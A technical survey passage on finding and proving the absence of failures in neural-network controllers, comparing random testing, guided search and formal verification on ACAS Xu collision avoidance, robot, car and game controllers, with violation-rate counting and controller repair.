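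A rough estimate suggests that sampling would have found a first collision fairly quickly. Julian and colleagues report in the 2018 paper that one evaluation of the large network takes 0.6 milliseconds. The small networks are about 50 times smaller, so an evaluation should take around 0.012 milliseconds. At 100 decisions per run, the average of 88,000 runs needed to find a collision in level flight would take less than two minutes on a single processor. The 21 million runs needed for converging flight would take about seven hours, or a few minutes on 128 processors. This estimate leaves out the time to simulate the aircraft, and virtual CPUs are slower than full processors, but it suggests that sampling would take a time comparable to the verifier's.

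The verifier found collisions at speeds where sampling had found none, and it proved some speed ranges safe for the rounded system. That is probably its advantage here, rather than finding the first collision sooner. About 100 million of the level-flight simulations had a controlled aircraft faster than 452.3 feet per second, and none of them ended in a collision. By the 3/n rule, the collision rate at those speeds is below roughly 3 in 100 million. The bound is approximate because the speed cut-off comes from the results themselves. Further uniform sampling would have been a poor way to look for collisions at those speeds.

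Uniform sampling is also the weakest form of testing, because most random starts send the intruder in a direction where it never comes near the controlled aircraft. Bak and Tran did not try importance sampling, multilevel splitting or a gradient search, any of which could concentrate on close encounters. Their results therefore compare verification only with uniform sampling, not with the best available search.

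Uniform speeds and directions also do not resemble real traffic, so the rate of one in 88,000 is a poor guide to how often an aircraft would collide in use.

Finally, ACAS Xu may include steps that Bak and Tran's model leaves out. In the system that Julian and colleagues describe in 2018, the program adjusts the networks' scores before it picks an advisory. For example, it becomes less likely to choose "clear of conflict" when an alert is already on and the aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if they flew straight. Bak and Tran don't mention these adjustments. Those in the 2018 paper apply only after an alert has begun, so they would not have stopped the first wrong turn in the tail chase, but they could change how some of the other encounters end.

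### Average risk and worst case

The earlier simulations and the backward search are consistent because they addressed different questions. In 2016, Julian and colleagues found that the network was about as safe as the table across a realistic mix of encounters. Bak and Tran later showed that it could still fail under ideal conditions.

Bak and Tran's simulations support the same point. At a distance of about 62,000 feet, a straight path leads within 500 feet of the other aircraft only if its direction is within about 0.46 degrees of a collision course, as 0.26 percent of random directions are. If neither aircraft ever turned, around 3,900 of the 1.5 million level-flight starts in a batch would bring them that close, or perhaps 3,000 if the distance were checked only once a second. With the networks in control, an average of 17 per batch did. The networks reduce collisions by more than 99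 percent, even counting those they cause, but they still steer some aircraft into an intruder that would have missed them.

An authority comparing the networks with the table needs the average risk. The tail chase and the jump in the direction input are more useful to an engineer repairing the networks, because each shows exactly which advisory went wrong.

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, tried to get a guarantee about the average risk out of a verifier. They point out that a search for reachable collisions marks a system as unsafe even if the collision is extremely unlikely. Like Julian and Kochenderfer's method, theirs starts from the advisories that a network verifier finds possible in each cell of the state space. It also needs a model that assigns a probability pᵢ to each possible outcome i of an advisory,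 such as a slightly weaker turn than intended. The upper bound on the collision probability from a cell c is then

P(c) = max Σᵢ pᵢ·P(cᵢ),

where the maximum runs over the possible advisories and cᵢ is the worst cell that outcome i can lead to. Cells that contain a collision have P = 1. Because the method always takes the worst advisory and the worst next cell, the true probability can't be higher than the bound if the model is right. It can be much lower, so they split cells in which more than one advisory is possible. They applied this to networks loosely based on the ACAS X family, not to the 45 networks discussed here.

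### Later work on the networks

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, used the same networks to propose closed-loop test problems for other verifiers. They ran a million random simulations for each of several setups. With everything random and both aircraft in level flight, 0.0008 percent of runs, or about 8 in a million, ended in a collision. This is close to the 11 in a million that Bak and Tran's figures imply.

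The collision rate depends heavily on the setup. When Sheikhi and Bak fixed the starting position and heading and varied only the speeds, 0.5963 percent of runs in level flight ended in a collision, about 750 times the rate when everything varied. When they varied everything but made the intruder turn steadily, the rate was between 0.041 and 0.060 percent, at least 50 times the rate for an intruder flying straight. Assuming a straight path therefore makes the networks look considerably safer, even though the turning intruder wasn't trying to cause a collision.

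In converging flight with everything random, a million runs produced no collisions. At Bak and Tran's rate, that would happen about 95 percent of the time, so it is no evidence that these collisions don't exist. Two other setups, in which the controlled aircraft always flew slowly, produced three and five collisions. Fixing the speed this way drew on the earlier study's findings about where collisions occur, and it made the tests find them many times more often.

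Sheikhi and Bak judged in 2023 that verifiers of the time could not prove or refute safety over the full range of conditions unless one rounds the states as Bak and Tran did. According to Sheikhi and Bak, the closed-loop analysis by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* covered only a few hundred feet of position uncertainty around particular test cases. *CAREER* (Bak, 2024) describes a project, begun in August 2023, that develops the rounding approach further for controllers with few inputs.

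*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) avoids following whole runs by building on an earlier proof of which climb and descent advisories keep two aircraft apart for an unlimited time. A verifier only has to check whether a network ever gives an advisory outside that safe set. The verifier found unsafe advisories in collision-avoidance networks for vertical manoeuvres. In one case, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the network reversed it to a descent at the same rate.

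*The #DNN-Verification Problem* examined single decisions by the 45 ACAS Xu networks and measured how many inputs are unsafe. It used property φ₂ because 34 of the networks violate it.

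## How large the unsafe regions are

If a fraction p of the allowed inputs is unsafe, a tester needs about 3/p random tests for a 95 percent chance of finding a violation. Suppose each test takes 0.012 milliseconds, as estimated above for the small ACAS Xu networks. If 1 percent of the allowed inputs are unsafe, 299 tests are enough, which takes about 4 milliseconds. If one input in a billion is unsafe, testing takes ten hours, and if one in a trillion is, it takes more than a year. Random testing therefore finds all but extremely rare violations in a single decision by a small network. In that setting, a verifier is mainly useful for finding very small unsafe regions or proving that none exist.

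A verifier's counterexample doesn't show how large the unsafe region is, so several research groups have built tools that measure or map it.

### Counting the unsafe inputs

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) defines the measurement as a counting problem. Instead of asking whether some allowed input x in X has a forbidden output f(x) in Y, it asks how many do. Dividing by the number of allowed inputs gives the violation rate:

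VR = |{x in X : f(x) in Y}| / |X|.

The bars stand for the number of elements in a set. The paper rounds inputs to a fixed number of decimals so that they can be counted. For unrounded inputs, lengths or volumes can replace counts.

The exact algorithm uses a sound and complete verifier and starts with the whole of X as its region:

1. Ask the verifier whether the region contains an unsafe input. If it doesn't, close the region with a violation rate of 0.
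2. Otherwise, ask whether it contains a safe input. If it doesn't, close the region with a violation rate of 100 percent.
3. If the region contains both, cut it in half and go back to step 1 with each half.
4. When no region is left open, add up the sizes of the unsafe ones.

The second question is an ordinary verification query with the permitted and forbidden outputs swapped. In the paper's example, a network has two inputs between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimals, so there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible input pairs. The algorithm finds that 8,951 of them are unsafe, a violation rate of 87.7 percent.

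The one-input controller is unsafe for inputs between 0.70025 and 0.70075. For the first ten halvings, only one piece at a time contains both safe and unsafe inputs. The eleventh splits the unsafe interval. After the twelfth, one piece about 0.00024 wide is entirely unsafe, and two pieces of the same width, one at each end of the interval, are still mixed. The violation rate must then lie between 0.024 and 0.073 percent. After 20 halvings, the two mixed pieces leave an uncertainty of only 0.0002 percentage points around the true rate of 0.05 percent. By then the algorithm has examined 59 pieces and made at most 118 queries.

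The algorithm only needs to cut mixed pieces further, so nearly all its work is at the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. This boundary is two points with one input, a curve with two inputs, and a four-dimensional surface with five. If the algorithm halves the range of every input ten times, a boundary that runs across the whole space passes through roughly 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) pieces with two inputs and roughly 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) with five.

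In the paper's experiments, the exact count took between three and four hours on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. On networks with five or ten inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

### Why exact counting is so hard

The proof that finding one counterexample is NP-hard encodes a logical formula so that the true/false assignments satisfying it correspond one-to-one with violating inputs. A program that counted violating inputs would therefore also count those assignments.

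Counting those solutions is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions a program can check quickly. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in #P. Counting unsafe inputs is in #P because a program can check an input by running the network on it, and the encoding shows that this problem is among the hardest in the class. The proof assumes that inputs are rounded, in the simplest case to 0 or 1.

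Counting counterexamples exactly is at least as hard as searching for one, since a count above zero shows that one exists. It is probably much harder, because a search can stop at the first counterexample, while a count must include them all.

A tester can still estimate what share of the allowed inputs is unsafe. If the true share is 2.35 percent, 10,000 random tests estimate it to within about 0.3 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, regardless of how many input variables the network has.

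### CountingProVe

The same paper introduces CountingProVe, an approximate method that samples unsafe inputs to decide where to cut and then counts exactly in one small piece:

1. Sample unsafe inputs from the current region.
2. Cut the region along one input at the median of the sample, so that about half of the sampled points lie on each side.
3. Keep one side, chosen by a coin toss, and discard the other.
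4. Repeat until the region is small enough for an exact count. Call the number of cuts s.
5. Multiply the count by 2ˢ to make up for the discarded sides, and by a safety factor 2^(−β) to guard against overestimates. Divide by the number of allowed inputs.
6. Run all of this t times and report the lowest result.

Suppose a region contains 800 unsafe inputs. Three perfectly balanced cuts leave 100, and multiplying by 8 gives 800. Suppose instead that a single cut puts 720 on one side and 80 on the other. Doubling gives 1,440 or 160, depending on which side the coin toss keeps. The average is still 800, but the lowest of several runs will probably be 160, which is a valid lower bound but far below the true count.

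The lower bound holds with high probability even if the cuts are badly placed. An unsafe input survives each coin toss with probability 1/2, wherever the cut falls, so it survives s cuts with probability 2⁻ˢ. The factor 2ˢ cancels this, and the average result of a run is therefore 2^(−β) times the true rate. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. Setting k = 2^β shows that one run overestimates the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β). The reported minimum is too high only if all t runs overestimate, which has probability at most

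2^(−βt).

With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 2⁻⁷, or 0.8 percent.

CountingProVe gets an upper bound on the violation rate by estimating the share of safe inputs in the same way and subtracting it from 100 percent. The probability that at least one of the two bounds is wrong is then at most 1.6 percent.

The safety factor β and the number of runs determine how tight the bounds are. For a two-input network with an exact rate of 55.22 percent, the settings above gave an interval from 54.13 to 57.5 percent in 34 minutes. With β = 1.5 and only five runs, CountingProVe took 32 seconds, but the interval ran from 19.39 to 84.35 percent. This β multiplies every estimate by about 0.35, so the lower bound can't be close to the exact rate even when the cuts are perfect.

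### What the counts show for ACAS Xu

The paper applied CountingProVe to the 34 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks that it lists as violating property φ₂, which concerns a distant and much slower intruder. Each count took about four hours, and the intervals were 2.83 percentage points wide on average.

Network 2.7 has the highest lower bound, with a violation rate between 2.35 and 5.22 percent. If a tester draws 100 inputs uniformly from those that φ₂ allows, the probability of finding at least one violation is at least

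1 − 0.9765¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91.

So nobody needed a verifier to detect this failure, and the same is true for 32 of the 34 networks, those with a lower bound above zero. The smallest of these bounds is 0.10 percent, for network 4.9. At that rate, 3,000 random tests have a 95 percent chance of finding a violation, and they take well under a second.

For networks 3.2 and 3.3, the lower bound is zero, so CountingProVe doesn't show that they violate φ₂ at all. In a separate check in the same paper, α,β-CROWN proved that network 3.3 satisfies the property, so 34 may be one too many. (Katz and colleagues had earlier reported counterexamples for 35 networks.)

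Plain random testing would have matched CountingProVe's precision with far less computation. About 1,100 uniform tests would give an interval as narrow as CountingProVe's interval for network 2.7, at the same 99 percent confidence. CountingProVe was set to sample 3 million unsafe inputs to place a cut. Both methods give guarantees that can fail with a small probability.

The method also doesn't help with small regions. On five networks that satisfy φ₃, the property about an intruder straight ahead, it gave intervals from 0 to between 2.26 and 2.88 percent. About 200 passed tests would have supported the lowest of these upper bounds with the same confidence. The interval for network 3.2 is similar, from 0 to 2.50 percent, so CountingProVe can't distinguish a safe network from one in which 1 percent of the inputs are unsafe.

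These results don't show that unsafe regions are usually large, because a method that can't detect small regions will find only large ones. Plain sampling missed counterexamples in Webb and colleagues' tests, which shows that small unsafe regions exist.

Size also says little about danger, since Katz and colleagues considered the violations of φ₂ acceptable.

### Mapping the unsafe regions

Region-finding methods compute the set of unsafe inputs, or most of it, so an engineer can see where the controller fails, which a count doesn't show. An exact method describes the set as a collection of polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. According to Marzari and colleagues, larger networks can produce so many polytopes that the computer runs out of memory.

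Their survey compares three approximate methods. PREMAP encloses the unsafe set from outside and inside with linear bounds. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe combine output bounds with sampling, and their guarantees are only probabilistic. The comparison uses a vertical collision-avoidance network and three controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Each cell gives the share of the unsafe set that the method covered, the error and the run time:

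| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical collision avoidance | 90.8%, 0%, 12.8 s | 90.48%, 0.02%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.06%, 0.3 s |
| CartPole | 75.5%, 0%, 32.37 s | 76.47%, 0.27%, 2 s | 76.8%, 0.3%, 4.5 s |
| Moon landing | 75.1%, 0%, 85.42 s | 76.51%, 0.5%, 12.2 s | 75.63%, 0.3%, 59 s |
| Aircraft formation | 78.7%, 0%, 656.47 s | 85.02%, 0.3%, 260.23 s | 90.08%, 0.3%, 66 s |

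The two probabilistic methods save a lot of time by allowing an error of at most 0.5 percent, presumably the share of the mapped region that is actually safe. RF-ProVe was about 43 times as fast as PREMAP on the collision-avoidance network, but only 1.4 times as fast on the moon landing. On the aircraft formation task, which took PREMAP the longest, RF-ProVe was ten times as fast and covered 11 percentage points more of the unsafe set.

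Giving up full coverage saves even more time. An exact method took 6,352 seconds (about an hour and three quarters) to map the whole unsafe set of the collision-avoidance network. PREMAP covered 90.8 percent of it about 500 times as fast, without marking any safe inputs as unsafe.

Which loss matters more depends on how the map is used. Marzari and colleagues suggest using it to collect training data in the risky regions, or to build a shield that overrides the controller there. If the map wrongly marks a few safe inputs as unsafe, the shield sometimes intervenes needlessly. Missing unsafe inputs is more serious, because the shield does not act on them. If 1 percent of all inputs are unsafe and the shield covers 90 percent of those unsafe inputs, one input in 1,000 is still unsafe and unguarded. Random testing outside the mapped region could find such an input with about 3,000 tests.

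The trade-off changes if a method maps the safe inputs instead. An error then means the map labels unsafe inputs as safe, and somebody may rely on that label.

### Equal rewards, unequal violation rates

Developers can also use violation rates to compare controllers that earn equal rewards. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli did this for a version of the aircraft collision-avoidance task in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained many controllers with Rainbow, an extension of deep Q-learning, and selected six that achieved the maximum reward.

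They checked two properties: never turn left when an intruder is close on the left, and never turn right when one is close on the right. Their program, ProVe, repeatedly splits the allowed inputs into pieces and computes interval bounds for each action on each piece. It stops splitting a piece when comparing these bounds shows that the controller always satisfies or always violates the property there. Because the pieces are independent, a graphics processor can handle many at once.

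To estimate the collision risk, Corsi and colleagues compared each controller's actions with the correct ones in a data set of dangerous situations:

| Violation rate | Estimated collisions |
|---|---|
| about 50% | 14.21% |
| about 40% | 9.34% |
| about 30% | 8.22% |
| about 20% | 5.04% |
| about 10% | 3.71% |
| about 5% | 0.72% |

The estimated risk differs by a factor of almost 20 between controllers with indistinguishable rewards. A seventh controller, which satisfied all 15 detailed properties from earlier work on this task, had an estimated collision rate of 0.56 percent. That is close to the lowest rate among the other six, although those were judged on only two simple properties.

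Corsi and colleagues chose the six controllers to span the range of violation rates, so the table doesn't show how common unsafe controllers were among all those they trained. The collision figures come from a comparison with recorded answers, not from simulated flights. Both measures rank the controllers in the same order, but six controllers are too few to establish how closely the measures are related.

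The reward didn't reflect these differences because it doesn't measure the two properties. Random testing would have revealed the differences as well as verification did, if the tester had checked the properties. At a violation rate of 5 percent, 59 uniform tests have a 95 percent chance of finding a violation, and a few hundred are enough to distinguish a rate of 5 percent from one of 20 percent. The main benefit here therefore came from writing down what the controller must not do.

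Tests taken from the controller's own runs might have been much less useful. For CartPole, Corsi and colleagues plotted the states visited in 10,000 runs next to the states in which the controller violates a safety property, and the runs rarely reached the violating states.

Corsi and colleagues also tracked the violation rate during training, for a small wheeled robot that must reach a target without a map and for a robot arm. Early controllers violated few properties, probably because they barely moved. As the controllers learned the tasks, safety and success improved together for a while. Later, controllers with the same success rate differed widely in safety, and overall safety fell. They attribute this to the robots learning shorter and riskier paths to increase their reward. A developer who keeps the last controller, or the one with the highest reward, may therefore discard a safer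 one from earlier in training.

A small violation rate also makes it practical to guard against unsafe movements while the controller runs. For the robot arm, Corsi and colleagues considered a simple guard that searches the list of unsafe regions before every movement. At the violation rates they measured, the search always took less than the roughly 0.01 seconds the arm needs to move 2 degrees. At a violation rate of about 12 percent, the search would take about 1.02 seconds, which is far too slow to keep up with the arm.

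Developers can also use a verifier as a filter. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* cites the example of *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), where a verification procedure selects the robot controllers that meet hard constraints. Unlike a ranking by violation rate, such a filter can't choose between two controllers that both fail. But it is more reliable than testing when the remaining failures are rare. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 random tests on each of 50 controllers, all with a violation rate of 0.1 percent. Each controller has a 0.37 probability of passing all its tests, so about 18 unsafe controllers would get through. A sound verifier would certify none of them, however small their unsafe regions were.

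### Counterexamples in the 2026 competition

The neural network verification competition also helps show how hard failures are to find, because some entries look for counterexamples without searching exhaustively. In the 2026 results that Ladner and colleagues report, the ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 problems, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. The three best tools solved all of them, with 47 counterexamples and 139 proofs.

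SobolBox, a one-person entry, spreads test inputs evenly over the allowed set, then runs an optimiser from the most promising ones. It found 42 of the 47 counterexamples, while the full verifiers NeuralSAT and nnenum found 44 each. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches by following gradients, found 38.

The published tallies count each tool's counterexamples but don't separate those that a full verifier found with a quick attack from those that required its full search. SobolBox's result shows, however, that at most 5 of the 47 violations required more than sampling and optimisation, and SuperSimple may have found some of those 5.

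The violation rates for φ₂ make this success less surprising. The benchmark checks φ₂ on all 45 networks, so φ₂ probably accounts for about 34 of the 47 counterexamples. In most of those networks, the unsafe region is large enough for a few thousand random tests to hit.

Another control benchmark, cersyve, has 12 problems. Each problem is to determine whether a neural safety certificate meets its conditions throughout the state space of a control task with two to six state variables. Six have counterexamples, and both SobolBox and SuperSimple found all six. NNV, a full verifier, found only four.

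The benchmark includes a certificate for each task before and after fine-tuning, so the six failures may be the untuned versions. If so, they would be easier to find than failures that remain after a developer has removed the obvious ones.

The simple tools did much worse on the problems without a counterexample. On cersyve, neither settled any of the six, while α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck proved all six safe. On ACAS Xu, SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 safe cases. SobolBox correctly declared 115 safe but did not prove it. It calls a network safe when the range of outputs it has found by searching contains no violation, and the true range may be wider. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, two of its 21 answers were wrong. It found 10 of the 12 known counterexamples there, so it probably declared the other two networks safe.

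## Closed-loop studies of controllers that passed sampled runs

Random testing and verification are both harder for the closed loop than for single decisions. When a controller passes its sampled runs but fails verification, the result may be a rare failure or a false alarm. Only a run of the real controller can confirm a failure.

### A car that passed 1,000 rollouts

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* describes a simulated car that must get past two rectangular obstacles to a goal area. Its controller chooses an acceleration and a turn rate once a second. The experimenters ran it from 1,000 starting states, drawn from a one-metre square with small variations in heading and speed, and saw no unsafe runs. By the 3/n rule, this limits the share of unsafe runs to about 0.3 percent. But in a reachability analysis of the same starting states, the set of possible states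 overlapped the unsafe set at the third step.

The controller is a logic circuit trained by gradient descent, like a neural network. It divides the state space into a grid of 20 × 20 × 10 × 10 = 40,000 cells and takes the same action everywhere in a cell. An engineer can change the action in one cell without affecting any other.

The paper's repair method, ReachECO, makes use of this:

1. Compute boxes that contain all reachable states, one step at a time.
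2. If the controller's action in a box could lead to an unsafe state, look for another action that keeps every possible next state safe.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for a change there that stays safe for one step longer. Keep going back until a change works.
4. Choose one action per cell so that all the changes are compatible, preferring actions close to the original ones.
5. Repeat the analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect. Stop with a proof when the analysis covers the required number of steps, or when the reachable set stops growing.

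The method returns "unknown" if step 3 gets back to the starting states without finding a safe change, or if the changes can't be made compatible. Step 3 has to work backwards because the mistake often comes before the violation. For example, a car may already be going too fast to stop when the obstacle is still some way off.

For the simulated car, ReachECO changed 39 cells, about 0.1 percent of the grid, in 42 seconds. The repaired controller passed verification.

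### Rare failure or false alarm

The experimenters point out that the sampled runs almost never visit some of the changed cells. These cells may contain rare failures that sampling missed, or the violations there may be spurious. The result is therefore a failure to certify, not a confirmed counterexample, and the experimenters don't claim that the original controller was unsafe.

Both explanations are plausible. The first obstacle is almost straight ahead, and a car starting at the front of the starting area would hit it in just over two seconds if it didn't turn. An early collision is therefore physically possible. If one run in 10,000 ended that way, there would be a 0.90 probability of seeing no such collision in 1,000 rollouts.

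The analysis is coarse, however. To cover the time between decisions, it divides each second into short segments and widens the car's possible position in every direction by the farthest the car could travel in one segment. Segments of a tenth of a second, for example, would add about 10 centimetres on each side, which could be enough for the widened region to overlap an obstacle that the car always clears.

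A replay that ended in a collision could settle the question. Finding the right starting state is difficult but should be manageable over three steps. Once the sequence of cells is fixed, the controller's actions are fixed too, and a formula gives the car's path from its two starting coordinates, heading and speed. An optimiser could search over these four numbers for a path that passes through those cells and hits the obstacle.

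If the search failed, an analysis with smaller starting pieces and shorter time segments might still show that the alarm was false. The answer could also differ between cells, with some of the 39 changes preventing real collisions and others removing false alarms.

### Docking and cruise control

The same paper includes a task in which a spacecraft must approach a docking point. Its speed limit falls from 0.47 metres per second at a distance of 130 metres to 0.2 at the dock. The experimenters trained three circuit controllers and compared them with a neural network from an earlier verification competition. They measured how often each broke the limit before any repair, once from a circle 130 metres from the dock and once from the starting region that they wanted to certify:

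| Controller | Unsafe runs from the circle | Unsafe runs from the starting region | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition network | 4.8% | 0% | not certified |
| Circuit 1 | 0% | 0% | certified after 5 cells changed |
| Circuit 2 | 4.4% | 0% | certified unchanged |
| Circuit 3 | 4.0% | 24.1% | certified after 3,309 cells changed |

Three controllers had no failures in sampled runs from the starting region, but verification gave a different result for each. The analysis proved circuit 2 safe there without changing it. The failures from the circle don't contradict this, because they began outside the certified region. Circuit 1 needed five changes, and as with the car, nobody knows whether the original actions were dangerous. The competition network remains undecided, and none of the 2025 competition's entrants could certify it even for the smaller starting region used there.

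Only circuit 3 has confirmed failures from the starting region. Its failure rate is 24.1 percent, so 11 random runs have a 95 percent chance of finding a failure without a verifier. Proving that the repaired controller had no failures left did require a verifier, which had to follow the reachable sets for more than 850 steps.

Cruise control is an even clearer case of easily found failures. The controlled car approaches another car moving at constant speed and must not hit it. In 1,000 rollouts each, the five circuit controllers collided in 12.2 to 33.4 percent of runs before repair, and a conventional neural network from earlier work collided in 12.7 percent. Two dozen runs of even the best of these controllers would probably have included a collision.

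ReachECO repaired all five circuits and proved them safe for an unlimited time. New rollouts had no collisions, and the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, presumably because each collision had carried a 2,000-point penalty.

The experimenters compared ReachECO with repeated retraining and verification, and gave both methods the exact set of states in which a collision is unavoidable. Both methods succeeded, but retraining changed the action in 97 percent of states, compared with 8 percent for ReachECO. The average change with retraining was 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1, about nine times the average for ReachECO.

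Another method, STLGym, fine-tunes a controller without a verifier. It uses a reward based on the smallest gap between the cars so far, so that the controller learns to keep its distance. The experimenters applied it to the conventional network in five training runs and tested each run at ten checkpoints. They started the tests close to the limit at which full braking can still prevent a collision. At all 50 checkpoints, some of the simulated tests ended in a collision.

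These collisions are confirmed failures, and they show how much a tester can gain by starting near the limit of what a controller can recover from. They don't show that fine-tuning made the network worse, because the original 12.7 percent figure comes from a wider and easier range of starting states.

### Searching with the help of weaker controllers

Most tasks have no formula for that limit, so a tester must find the difficult situations some other way. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* uses earlier versions of the same controller, which fail more often. During training, the researchers recorded the starting conditions of each run and whether it failed. They trained a network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To test the finished controller, they draw many starting conditions, run the controller on the one with the highest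 predicted risk, and repeat this until a run fails.

They tried this on two tasks. In one, a simulated car drives on randomly generated tracks and must not hit a wall. In the other, a simulated humanoid with 21 joints must stand without falling. They tested five controllers per task and measured the average number of runs until the first failure. The table gives the median controller, with the range over all five in brackets:

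| Task | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |

If a tester ran the median humanoid controller 1,000 times, there would be a 99 percent chance that every run passed. The resulting upper bound on the failure rate, 0.3 percent, would be correct but about 330 times the true rate. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fall, the tester would need about 330,000 runs, more than the controller needed for training.

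The guided search also saves time, even counting the time to train its predictor. Random testing took 77 hours on average to find a first fall, compared with 6 minutes for the guided search plus 70 minutes of training. On the driving task, random testing took 2.7 hours and the guided search took about 6 minutes, including 5 minutes of training.

A simpler method is to replay the situations in which the controller failed during training. For the median humanoid controller, this took about 10,000 runs to find a fall. For one of the five, it found none, because the controller had learned to handle those situations while still failing in others. Replay did not help on the driving task either, because the few situations from past failures that could occur under the test conditions no longer caused a crash.

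All the failures found are real in the simulator, but there was no verifier to determine what failures remained. The experimenters instead measured each failure rate with random runs, 5 million for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. They then used the predictor for importance sampling and compared the results. Importance sampling needed 15,000 runs to estimate the humanoid's failure rate within a factor of three with 95 percent confidence, while plain sampling needed 510,000.

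This agreement is evidence that the predictor doesn't miss most of the failures, since the estimates would otherwise usually be too low. The search could still miss some kinds of failure, because an estimate that left out half the failures would still be within a factor of three. The method also assumes that the finished controller fails in much the same way as its predecessors, but training may have removed the old failures and introduced a new one.

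Random testing can also leave a developer with no basis for choosing between controllers. In another experiment, the researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller from different stages of training, and 36 of them never failed in the random tests. With the guided estimates, the researchers could select a version more than three times as reliable as one chosen by random testing.

### Steering chance events towards danger

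A tester can also steer a run after it has started, if chance affects what happens next. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) tests neural controllers on planning tasks in which an action can have several outcomes. In one task, a truck moves along a line and must not drive past either end. Braking may fail, or the truck may drop a package.

In ordinary random testing, the program draws each outcome with equal probability. In the guided version, it gives priority to outcomes that bring the system closer to an unsafe state, as measured by a simple distance formula. If several outcomes tie, the program can search more steps ahead. The controller still chooses every action, so an unsafe run is a real failure under a possible sequence of events.

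Jain and colleagues ran five settings of the program 1,000 times on each task. The guided settings found many more unsafe runs than uniform sampling on most of the tasks that involve chance. The advantage was largest with unlimited lookahead, which also took by far the most time. Each setting had the same number of runs rather than the same computing time, so the comparison overstates the gain from guidance for a fixed amount of computation.

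On the four control tasks, which included balancing a pole on a cart, all five settings gave identical results. These tasks have no random outcomes to steer, and every setting draws starting states uniformly. A search could help on these tasks only by choosing the starting states, as the predictor does in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*.

The counts of unsafe runs also don't show how often such controllers fail in general. When Jain and colleagues trained new controllers, they deliberately kept the best-performing one that was not safe.

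Their program includes an exact search that checks whether any controller could have stayed safe from a given state, whereas a verifier checks whether the tested controller is safe. The search works backward along an unsafe run, looking for a fault, a decision that leads from a state where safety could still be guaranteed to one where it no longer can. If a truck drives off the end of the line because its brakes failed at low speed, the fault may be an acceleration several steps earlier.

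The fastest version of this search found a fault in 86 percent of the unsafe runs, and almost always only one per run. Identifying a single faulty decision is more useful to a developer than a long list of failed runs. In the remaining 14 percent, safety may have been impossible to guarantee from the start, or the search may not have finished.

However, the search for faults can't show which failures the tests missed. On two block-stacking tasks, the search found no unsafe run with any of the five settings. The controllers there may be safe, or the distance formula may be a poor guide. Determining which is true would require a verifier that follows the tested controller's own actions through every possible outcome.

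### Handing over near the edge

Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, find difficult situations without using the controller. They tested controllers for the video game Super Mario Bros., where a violation means losing a life. A separate program first plays the level by trial and error, backtracking whenever it loses a life, until it finds a path to the end. Some states on this path are next to a branch from which the program had to backtrack. Tappler and colleagues call these boundary states, because one wrong move there can make losing a life unavoidable.

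Each test replays the successful moves up to a boundary state, then lets the learned controller act for 40 steps. The test fails if the controller loses a life. With ten repetitions per test, the controller with the fewest available actions failed about 10 percent of the tests, and the one with the most failed about 38 percent. The initial search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training had taken several days on a computing cluster.

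The successful path shows that the situation was still survivable, at least under the chance events the program encountered. It serves a similar purpose to the exact search by Jain and colleagues, but gives only one example of how to survive it.

Tappler and colleagues didn't run uniform sampling for comparison, so their results don't show how much the boundary states help. The failure rates apply to situations chosen for their difficulty, and a controller that normally avoids them might fail far less often in its own games. There was no verifier for this task, in which the network receives four screen images at a time.

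Passing one of these tests is also weak evidence of safety. Tests that started slightly before or after a boundary state revealed failures that tests at the exact state had missed. At another boundary state, the controller failed in a small set of tests but passed a larger set that included the same tests, because the game and the controller both involve chance. A controller that fails 5 percent of the time in some situation has a 60 percent chance of passing all ten of ten repeated tests.

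### When the certificate fails but the runs succeed

Controllers with Lyapunov functions are a good test case because researchers can check them by simulation, gradient search and formal proof. A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number that is lowest at the target and must fall along every run. If V falls everywhere in a region that no run can leave, every run from that region ends at the target. If the region also contains no forbidden state, the same proof establishes safety.

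In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train a controller together with a Lyapunov function V. They first train both using simulated runs, then use projected gradient descent to find states where V fails to fall, and retrain on those states. They then apply three increasingly strict checks: sampled runs from the region where they claim the controller stabilizes the system, a strong gradient search for violations of the condition on V, and a proof with α,β-CROWN.

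To see what the second stage contributes, they also tested the controllers after only the first. On CartPole and a simplified quadrotor with six state variables, every controller passed the sampled runs at that point, but none passed the gradient search or the formal check. After both stages, all passed the gradient search, and α,β-CROWN proved the condition for CartPole.

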